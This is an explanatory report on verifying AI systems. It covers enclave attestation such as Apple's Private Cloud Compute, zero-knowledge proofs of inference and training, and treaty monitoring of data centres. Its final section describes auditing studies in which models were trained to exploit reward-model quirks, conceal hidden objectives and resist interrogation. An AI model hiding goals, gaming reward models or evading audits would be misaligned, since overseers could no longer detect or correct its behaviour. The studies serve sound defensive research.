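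Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024. It handles requests from iPhones and other Apple devices when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple set five requirements for it. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must not keep it afterwards. Technical means, rather than company policy, must enforce this. Apple's staff must have no special access that would let them bypass the protections. An attacker must not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system. Finally, outside researchers must be able to check that the servers run the software Apple has published, which Apple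 calls verifiable transparency.

A request then goes through the following steps:

1. Apple records the fingerprint of each new version of its server software in a transparency log, and promises to publish the software itself within 90 days.
2. When a server starts, it checks that Apple has signed its software. A protected part of its chip holds an encryption key whose secret half never leaves the chip, and the server produces a signed statement that ties this key to the software's fingerprint.
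3. The user's device receives statements from several servers and rejects any server whose software is not in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request for the remaining servers. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
5. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login through which an administrator could look inside.

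In October 2024, Apple let researchers run the server software on their own Macs and offered up to $1 million for finding serious flaws. It published the source code of only some security-critical parts. Researchers have to work out what the rest does from the compiled programs, which is slower and more error-prone than reading source code.

Apple built the system mainly to show who can read a request, rather than to show that model M answered it. But the same method can identify the model if the hardware fingerprints its weights too. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, lists a tool that does this, called Modelwrap. It comes from Tinfoil, a start-up that runs open-weight models in enclaves. Modelwrap links a cryptographic commitment to the weights with the fingerprint that the enclave reports. If Tinfoil swapped in another model, the fingerprint would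 change, and the customer's software could refuse to connect.

Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers for its system, whereas Tinfoil relies on other companies' chips. Tinfoil would therefore need a chip manufacturer's help, or a key taken from one of the chips, to forge a statement.

Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the guarantees of several commercial enclaves. This may not worry a customer who fears remote hackers or a curious employee, since few of them could take a server apart unnoticed. But the operator owns the building and has all the time it needs, and with a stolen key it could attest that M is running while it runs something else. Customers who distrust the operator would therefore have to rely on guards, seals and inspectors to keep it away from its own machines.

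Outside assessments reflect this limit. When NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute in 2025, it judged that Google had done well at limiting access to users' data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use, including attestation. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial service, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second person checked seven of them), though attestation alone seems unlikely to do better against such an opponent.

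### How a proof can cover a whole model

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for customers to trust the hardware. The company supplies a proof that the model with the published fingerprint gives the answer the customer received when run on the customer's prompt. The customer can check this proof without seeing the model's weights.

A verifier can use random tests to check much of a model's computation without repeating its trillions of multiplications. Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company claims that A times B has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The verifier can detect the error without multiplying A by B. She picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. In each row of B, she multiplies the first number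 by 2 and the second by 3, then adds the results. She does the same to the rows of A, using the two sums from B in place of 2 and 3. If the company's claim is true, she must get the same pair of numbers by applying 2 and 3 directly to the rows of the claimed product.

| Step | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply B to (2, 3) | 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 28 | 2 × 7 + 3 × 8 = 38 |
| Apply A to (28, 38) | 28 × 1 + 38 × 2 = 104 | 28 × 3 + 38 × 4 = 236 |
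| Apply the claimed product to (2, 3) | 2 × 19 + 3 × 22 = 104 | 2 × 43 + 3 × 51 = 239 |

The second row gives 236 one way and 239 the other, so the claim is false. The test saves no work on matrices this small, but with 5,000 rows and columns it takes 75 million individual multiplications, while the usual method of multiplying takes 125 billion.

The company must commit to its answer before it knows the random numbers. If it knew they would be 2 and 3, it could add 3 to one entry and subtract 2 from its neighbour, and the two errors would cancel. Modern systems usually compute the random numbers from a hash of everything the company has committed to so far, so the company can't choose them freely and doesn't have to wait for a verifier to send them.

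To prove a whole answer, the company turns the forward pass, the calculation from the prompt to the scores for the next token, into a circuit. A circuit is a long list of simple equations that tie each intermediate result to earlier ones. For steps that involve more than addition and multiplication, the company shows that the input and output appear side by side in a fixed table. It commits to the weights and the intermediate results, and random tests like the one above then show that all the equations hold. Extra random numbers mask whatever the tests would reveal about the weights, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

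The circuit has to be right, because one missing equation can let a false answer through. Arithmetic in proof systems also wraps around like a clock, returning to zero after some large number. On a twelve-hour clock, 7 + 8 makes 3, so an equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic can look true. Solberg had to show for every step that the model's numbers stay too small for this to happen. Most users can't check such an argument and have to trust whoever did.

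### What proofs cost

In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang introduced zkLLM, which took about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. This was impressive for its time, but 13 minutes is too long for a chatbot user to wait for a reply with a proof.

Most results from 2025 were for small models or slow hardware. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, used ordinary processors, and Solberg reports a proving time of about 22 seconds for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for a model with eight billion weights on a single processor core, but notes that the preprint describes no experimental setup.

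The cost of these proofs fell sharply in 2026. Solberg reports that MoonMath.ai's Sable system proved a run of 4,096 tokens through an open-weight model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took about 50 times as long as running the model and would cost 6.4 cents at public prices. Per weight and token, Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. A verifier with one processor core and no copy of the weights can check the proof in 19 seconds. At these prices, proving a million requests of this length a day would cost a provider about $64,000 a day. Solberg works for MoonMath.ai, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

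Sable's proofs are large, at about 141 megabytes each. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, because Sable leaves out the masking. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so Sable is suitable mainly for open-weight models.

Sable also proves something slightly different from the original claim. Its equations require whole numbers, so a company would have to convert M and serve the converted version. When Solberg compared the two versions on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, their top-ranked tokens matched 86.3% of the time. The difference may matter little in practice, since converted versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But customers would have to know that "model M" in the proof means the converted M.

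For a secret model, a company would need something more like FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with it, FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model that has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Its proofs are only about 19 megabytes. It processes about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, but by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the next token, so each confirmed token takes about nine seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random draws, and the proof still passes if a company cuts a reply short.

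*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving answers from models as companies already serve them, with their usual rounding and random draws. The results are early. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the mathematical argument that this faster version reveals no secrets is still incomplete. Song is an independent researcher working alone, so the claims warrant more caution than usual until someone else reproduces them.

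Readers should also check whether the reported times were measured. *NanoZK* (2026) states that its GPU times for GPT-2 are projections from tests of much smaller models on ordinary processors. Attestable, a company that announced $20 million of funding in August 2026, labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single GPU, according to noze.

Even a perfect proof covers only what its statement mentions. Companies often add hidden instructions to a customer's prompt, so an unmodified M might recommend a sponsor's products because the company told it to. Song lists the hidden prompt among the things customers currently can't verify. A company could commit to its instructions in advance and include the commitment in the proof. This would show that everyone got the same instructions, but customers would still have to trust the company's description of them.

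### Proofs about training

Outsiders may also want to know how M was trained. A company might claim that it trained M only on certain data, with no added examples meant to instil a secret loyalty. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions the more everyday case of a customer who pays for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) and can't tell whether the provider skipped some of the data to save money.

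Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes far more computation. If proving a calculation costs 50 times as much as running it, the proof adds a few cents to the price of an answer. At the same ratio, proving a training run that used $100 million worth of computing would cost $5 billion.

Repeating only selected parts of the training takes less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, proposes that the developer hand over its data, code and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and checks whether the result matches the next copy. She can also test how well each copy has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on, which helps expose a false record. Repeatable arithmetic makes these checks easier,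 and *Vosti* reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, built batch-invariant software into their training system. But the method requires companies to show the verifier their data and code, which they guard almost as closely as the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs could keep both secret, but they are still far from working at the scale of frontier models. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, but its reported times are sums of separate tests of individual operations, not measurements of a complete training run. The tests used made-up data of the right dimensions and texts of only 512 tokens. They ran on a GPU that was free of other work, and the same configuration was up to 70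 times slower when other people were using the GPU.

A practical proof of training would link the fingerprint of a dataset to the fingerprint of the finished weights. If a later proof showed that an answer came from weights with the same fingerprint, customers would know that nobody had trained the model further. Someone would still have to examine the data, and a few poisoned examples among trillions of tokens could be very hard to find.

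### How the methods compare

The table below compares how the three methods apply to the original claim about a single answer. None of them can show whether M has a secret loyalty, even if M is correctly identified.

| Method | What stays private | Cost | Whom users have to trust | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Re-execution | Nothing is hidden from the checker, who needs the weights and the prompt | About the same computing again, plus an overhead for deterministic software of under 5% to more than 60% | The checker, unless the model is open-weight and users can run it themselves | That a close but inexact match came from M rather than from a lightly altered copy |
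| Attestation | The weights and the prompt, as long as the enclave holds | Less than 7% on NVIDIA's H100 | The chip manufacturer, whoever checked the software, and everyone with physical access to the machine | That nobody has extracted a key, and that the software has no harmful flaws |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, if the system includes masking, which Sable does not | Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model with Sable | The mathematics, and whoever designed and checked the circuit | That the original model, before conversion to whole numbers, would have given the same answer |

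## Can rival states verify each other's AI data centres?

A treaty between rival states is the hardest case for the safeguards described so far. A customer who distrusts an AI company can rely on the chip manufacturer's signature, and a regulator can go to court. If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI systems, neither would trust the other's chips, software or officials, and no higher authority could settle a dispute. Each would also suspect the other of using the checks to steal its secrets.

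In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote US Vice-President JD Vance to show why verification matters. When an interviewer asked him in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Verification would at least let a state find out whether its rival had paused.

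Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists rules that rival states might agree on. These might require them to report every model during training, run only approved models (even inside AI companies), and not use AI for certain purposes, such as secret influence campaigns. The last rule is the hardest to check, because a cheater could run an approved model on declared chips, and only the content of the requests would reveal the violation.

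### Why no chip will satisfy both sides

Attestation needs a chip manufacturer that both sides trust. Rival states have no such manufacturer, and inspecting a finished chip doesn't solve the problem. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding components or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change.

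Nuclear arms control faced the same difficulty. Inspectors wanted to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning its design, so engineers built machines that measured its radiation and displayed only yes or no. According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for this purpose that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips. AI chips are far more complicated than those.

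Researchers have already broken several secure enclaves, and replacing flawed chips would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of four million NVIDIA H100s at $120 billion.

### A design that needs no shared chip

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up looking for a chip both states can trust. Each state would instead use its own chips and monitor what the other's chips send out. Both sides would have to trust only a few simple parts, mostly optical ones. A fibre splitter, for example, can consist of two glass strands fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and it has no electronics where something could be hidden. Other parts let light through in only one direction.

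Here the prover is the state that owns the data centre, acting together with its companies, and the verifier is its rival. The two papers describe roughly the following procedure:

1. A customer's request reaches a sealed-off group of AI chips over a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable copies all the traffic, including staff logins and file transfers.
2. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet in which the prover could hide a message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It also sends packets out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message.
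3. The tap computes a fingerprint (a hash commitment) of the contents of each group of packets. It is a fixed circuit with no software to hack, and it doesn't interpret the data.
4. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover a copy of this signal, so the prover can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The prover's equipment then re-emits the signal to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing, and the verifier's device confirms that the fingerprints are still the same.
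5. The prover stores the original data and keeps a list of what the chips were doing at each moment.
6. Days or months later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into an isolated facility inside the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the matching data.
7. The facility contains at least three separate groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each group checks the data against the fingerprints and repeats the computation.
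8. Each group then checks whether the computation broke any rules. If all the groups agree, the facility releases the verdict to both sides. When nothing is wrong, the verdict might consist only of the fingerprints that passed.

The warden needs random numbers for its overwriting. Whoever chose them could use them to send messages, so the two states generate them together. The prover and the verifier each pick a string of binary digits and hand over a commitment to it before either reveals its choice. They then write a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. As long as one side chose at random, the other could not have controlled the result.

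Repeating the computation raises another problem, because the verifier may not own any fast AI chips that it trusts. Cankaya proposes using a small, trusted computer to supervise an untrusted AI chip. The computer gives the chip the model and the customer's prompt but withholds the answer that the prover claims to have produced, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

The records also remain useful for as long as the prover has to keep them. If someone invents a better test for forbidden uses next year, the verifier can apply it to this year's traffic, so a cheater has to evade later tests as well as current ones.

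### What could still get out

The taps are meant to stop the prover from getting the results of a secret computation out of the building, though they don't stop it from running one.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI's own answers. If the checkers tolerate small differences between the original answer and the repeated one, the prover can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the attacker controls every answer. Deterministic, or exactly repeatable, arithmetic would close the leak.

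Radio signals and power lines could carry messages too. Cankaya thinks limiting such channels to less than a few thousand bits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 1,000-character summary of a secret experiment would take eight seconds. The taps therefore protect much better against the theft of models than against leaks of small, valuable results.

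The verifier could also check for hidden models by filling a machine's memory with random data, then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it back within a strict time limit. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so the prover would lose some working time. Engineers still have to show that a device on the network can distinguish the machine's own answers from those of a neighbouring machine.

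Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can answer customers' requests while exchanging little data with chips outside the group, so a verifier can put network taps around that group alone. A training run may use an entire cluster whose chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. The verifier would have to put the taps around the whole cluster or record a random sample of the traffic inside it.

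### What a clean sample proves

Repeating every computation would be too expensive, so the verifier relies on random samples.

Suppose a share *p* of all requests breaks the rules. One randomly chosen check misses the cheating with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that still has a 5% chance of escaping, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

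*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that less than 0.99% of requests broke the rules. After 3,000 clean checks, the limit is 0.10%. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so a bigger data centre doesn't need more checks to reach the same percentage.

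But when a fleet handles billions of requests, even a small percentage of them is a large number. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. The checks in this example are zkLLM proofs rather than repeated computations, and each proof takes 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. If 100 chips produce only proofs, they complete about 10,800 a day, which covers one request in 1.6 million. The table shows how many requests could still break the rules at each limit.

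| Clean checks in a day | Upper limit on the cheating share (95% confidence) | Requests within that limit, out of 17 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 0.99% | 169 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 17 million |
| 10,800 (100 proving chips) | 0.028% | 4.7 million |
| 108,000 (1,000 proving chips) | 0.0028% | 470,000 |

With 100 proving chips, even if every proof passes, the sample can't rule out almost five million forbidden requests a day. To bring that number below 1,000, the prover would need about 51 million proofs, which would take more than twice the chips in the whole fleet.

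Faster proofs help, but not enough to change the conclusion. With Sable, which takes 92.5 seconds per proof, the same 100 chips could rule out cheating above roughly 550,000 requests a day, but Sable suits mainly open-weight models. If the cheating is steady, the verifier can also combine the samples from 30 clean days, which lowers zkLLM's limit from 4.7 million requests a day to about 160,000.

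The calculation assumes that the prover can't predict which requests the verifier will choose, that the taps record every forbidden request, and that checks detect every violation in the sample. If checks detect only half of the violations, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. Missed violations are a real concern for rules about use, because a forbidden request can look innocent. For example, someone using a model to help design a weapon may split the work into a hundred harmless-looking chemistry questions.

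Whether five million requests would matter depends on the rule. They would only slightly weaken a ban on mass-produced propaganda, but they could be plenty for a secret research project. Cankaya leaves open how much cheating would matter and asks readers for help with the question.

### Deterring a covert adversary

Sampling does not have to catch every violation if the cheater badly wants to avoid exposure. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, whose work Cankaya builds on, showed how to design protections against a covert adversary, a party willing to cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Such a party will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it hopes to gain.

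Suppose a state needs 100,000 forbidden requests a day for a secret project that will last 30 days. With 10,800 checks a day, the verifier has only about a 6% chance of catching it on any one day, but an 85% chance of catching it at least once in the month. If the project is worth 10 points to the state and exposure would cost it 20, the expected penalty is 0.85 × 20 = 17 points, so cheating doesn't pay. An expected penalty of less than 10 would make it worthwhile. (The points are invented, but the probabilities follow from the sampling formula.)

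Imperfect checks can be very useful against a covert adversary because it has to stay hidden every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind discovery can try again after every failure. The verifier can also combine several kinds of checks, so that a cheater has to evade all of them at once. However, a state could build a copy of the whole system and practise against it in secret until it found a reliable way to evade the checks.

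The size of the gain is a more fundamental problem. If the project were worth 30 points and the penalty for exposure were only 20, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. A government might see a secret AI project this way if it expected to gain lasting power over its rivals. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes, but a government that expects to dominate may hope that none of these will matter once it has finished. In that case, other states have to detect the project early enough to stop it, because the threat of later punishment won't be enough.

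### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check doesn't show whether the prover cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip, or the checking software made a mistake. Repeating the check helps only if the error occurred during the check. If the error occurred while a chip was computing the customer's answer, the wrong answer is already in the record and will fail every time, so another check can't distinguish the error from cheating.

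Suppose one check in 10,000 fails for technical reasons. The verifier would get about one false alarm a day from 10,800 daily checks. The secret project above would cause a true alarm only about once every 16 days, so false alarms would outnumber true ones by about 17 to one. The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every alarm as a violation. But if it accepted technical excuses too readily, the cheater could use them to explain away real violations. In the earlier example, a state that could talk its way out of half its exposures would face an expected penalty of only 8.5 points, less than the 10 it would gain, so cheating would again be worthwhile.

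A cheater could also exploit hardware failures, which are common. From the failure rate in one of Meta's training runs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A prover could stage such failures and encode a message in the points where its answers broke off. This would send only about 1,000 bits a day, and the verifier could check the records for suspicious failure rates.

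The verifier could also misuse faults. If its equipment were set up to disagree with the other computers in the isolated facility, there would be no verdict, and the verifier could learn something from that. Each such fault reveals only one bit, but Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on how many to tolerate.

Rival states would also need to agree on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the chips involved. The procedure has to end with a finding both governments can accept. Cankaya treats the investigation as partly political and leaves it out of the design.

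### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues argue that states could combine six kinds of checks without having to depend on any one of them. Their report is based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and covers only projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | Rivals may distrust the manufacturer, and flawed chips are expensive to replace |
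| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, which checkers compare with the declared work | The strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did | The measurements are imprecise, and the analysis still has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, possibly for a reward | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
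| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about a narrow set of topics | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers provide more detailed evidence, but the last three are much closer to being ready. The last three take advantage of how many people work on a large AI model. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254. A state that wanted to sabotage the taps would probably need help from engineers, guards and factory workers, any of whom might reveal the plan. This advantage may shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

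Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, but this seems to overstate the independence of the last three. A project run by a dozen carefully chosen people in a guarded building would be hard for all three to detect, so they could easily fail together. The case that the technical layers are independent of the human ones is stronger, because a computation uses electricity even if loyal employees keep quiet about it.

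Covering every way of cheating also matters more than the number of layers. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that the declared computations took place, that they followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no other data centres exist. A rational cheater will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so the system is about as strong as its check on that part.

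### Undeclared data centres

The weakest part is probably detecting undeclared data centres. A tap can't record traffic at a site the verifier doesn't know about, and the design by Cankaya and colleagues doesn't cover such sites.

The most direct approach is to track the chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow random samples from the factory until their destruction. Chips already sold are harder to track because inspectors would first have to find them. Satellite images can reveal large buildings and their waste heat, but a state could hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking factory. A hidden data centre would still need builders, suppliers and engineers, so whistleblowers or spies could expose it.

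Even if a count of AI chips were nearly complete, a state that controlled most of the uncounted ones could run a serious secret project. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing power. By estimates that Baker and colleagues cite, NVIDIA shipped 2 to 2.5 million H100s in 2023 and 2024 combined. One percent of those would be 20,000 to 25,000 chips, several times the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues regard as large-scale.

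Research needs even fewer chips than that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states could check compliance with a halt on research that makes AI more capable. It cites a study by Barnett of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Most people don't own that much, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

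He lists 28 possible measures, though he says five of them aren't verification in the usual sense. Of the 28, eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations that have declared themselves, five at the use of known chips, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. For secret projects he expects the most from whistleblowers and intelligence services. There is a precedent for rewarding informants in the United States, where the financial regulator, the SEC, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Another precedent is the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, although no member has ever done so.

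Small secret projects are also limited because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need many more chips to test them. Scher suggests that inspectors, or software acting for them, review the code of every large training run on known chips for undeclared methods. A secret laboratory could then make discoveries but would have trouble using them at scale unless it also had a large secret data centre.

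This handicap would matter less if AI systems could do the research themselves. A secret project now needs both chips and experts. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts, few enough for intelligence services to watch. Once AI can replace them, a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. He concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult challenge for such an agreement. Several of his measures, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, would also be very intrusive, and he warns that governments could misuse them for political repression.

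### How ready is the technology?

The low-trust design is not ready to install. Cankaya and colleagues have not tested their device in hardware, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Several of its parts are familiar technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for instance, uses 60 specialised devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Engineers have built an active warden from a reprogrammed network switch, but not yet from the kind of fixed circuit that a treaty would probably require.

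According to Cankaya, the engineering company Amodo Design is still investigating whether simple fibre splitters can cope with the fastest connections inside AI data centres. The answer will largely determine how quickly and cheaply states could monitor training. Amodo's tests of the memory checks are at an early stage.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led assessment of the field by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. It reaches this conclusion despite pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres. For AI in weapons, the authors expect even five years of work to allow only limited verification. Baker and colleagues, who also assessed the field, found a plausible solution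 to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could evade the technical layers until engineers have built and tested those solutions.

A plausible answer on paper is weak evidence that verification would work against a major intelligence service. The five-year estimate also assumes that governments fund and organise the work, so it is not a forecast that the technology will be ready by 2030.

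### What states would still have to trust

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling any of this trustless. He was responding to the agreement in *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, whose political bargain he also thinks unrealistic. According to him, states would still have to trust the following:

- the initial declarations of how much computing power each side has
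- the monitoring hardware
- the inspectors
- the rules for classifying what the chips are doing
- the standards of evidence
- the bodies that settle disputes
- the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying

The low-trust design handles some of these problems well. Neither side has to trust the other's monitoring hardware, because each can compare what that hardware sends out with its own calculation. Spying becomes much harder if the verifier receives only fingerprints and brief verdicts. To guard against corrupt inspectors, Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

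The design helps less with the other items. The initial declarations depend on chip tracking and intelligence, which have the gaps described above. Computers can apply a rule about forbidden uses, but people have to write it, and a clever cheater will look for cases it doesn't cover. Evidence standards and dispute bodies are political institutions that the two states would have to negotiate. Friedman is therefore right that the system wouldn't be literally trustless, though it would reduce how much trust the parties need.

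His deeper objection is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an agreement, but can't give it a reason to stay in one as technology and relative power change. Harack and colleagues see more potential in verification, since two states sometimes reject a deal they would both like only because neither can check on the other. They point out that better ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually helped make possible the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. These views can be reconciled, since verification can remove one obstacle to a deal but helps only if both sides would want the deal once that obstacle was gone.

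Friedman also doubts the schedule in *AI 2040*, in which states go from early prototypes to almost complete monitoring of the world's AI chips in about three years. He notes that the project's own assessment describes core work on inspections, hidden signals and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. He would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, notifications, joint tests for specific dangers and limited access to declared civilian data centres. This seems sensible even for people who want a broader treaty, since small agreements would let both sides learn how often the equipment gives false alarms before much depends on it.

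Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, following a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel lets each government report problems to the other, but doesn't give either a way to verify those reports.

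## Does checking the computation show what an AI will do?

Even a flawless proof that an answer came from an unmodified model M doesn't show whether M is safe. M's safety depends on what it would do in situations nobody has tried yet, which no one can currently work out from its weights.

### Code states its rules, but weights don't

A programmer who wants a bank's software to block transfers above 10,000 euros writes a rule that blocks them. If she adds an exception for her own account, that appears in the code too. An auditor who knows the programming language can find the exception, though he may overlook it, as readers of Bitcoin's code overlooked a serious flaw for about a year.

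*AI Integrity* points out that a language model learns its behaviour from data, so developers don't write that behaviour as explicit instructions. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal comes from a vast number of weights acting together, and many of the same weights help it write poems and correct spelling. Meta has published the roughly 70 billion weights of its Llama 3.3 model. Anyone can download, fingerprint and run them, but nobody can read them and list the rules the model follows. Outsiders have to learn about a model by testing it, reading its written reasoning or measuring its internal activity.

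### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers test audits by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one such test by Anthropic. AI companies often train models using a reward model, a second AI that scores answers in place of human raters. Anthropic's researchers taught a model that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as liking film recommendations and unnecessary decimals. They then trained it to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

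*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The extra access seems to have helped, but four teams are too few to show how much.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 and used an automated interviewer to question it. After it was trained to resist such questions, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when the interviewer already knew it. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when the model exploited a preference. They didn't run an auditing game, so they couldn't tell whether this pattern would have led anyone to the objective.

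AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the game can be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. When the agent could only chat with a model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper AI to write many different opening texts and collected the model's continuations.

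Access to the model's internals helped in some cases. By chatting alone, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 attempts on one of the models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation. Two tools that read internal activity raised this to 8 and 14, but a tool that worked only with text raised it to 15. On the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than by chatting alone. Some tools gave it false leads. One meant to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

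Even these success rates overstate how well an auditor would do in practice. There was something to find in every model, and the agent could submit ten guesses without a penalty for wrong ones. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could delay a harmless model or ruin an engineer's career.

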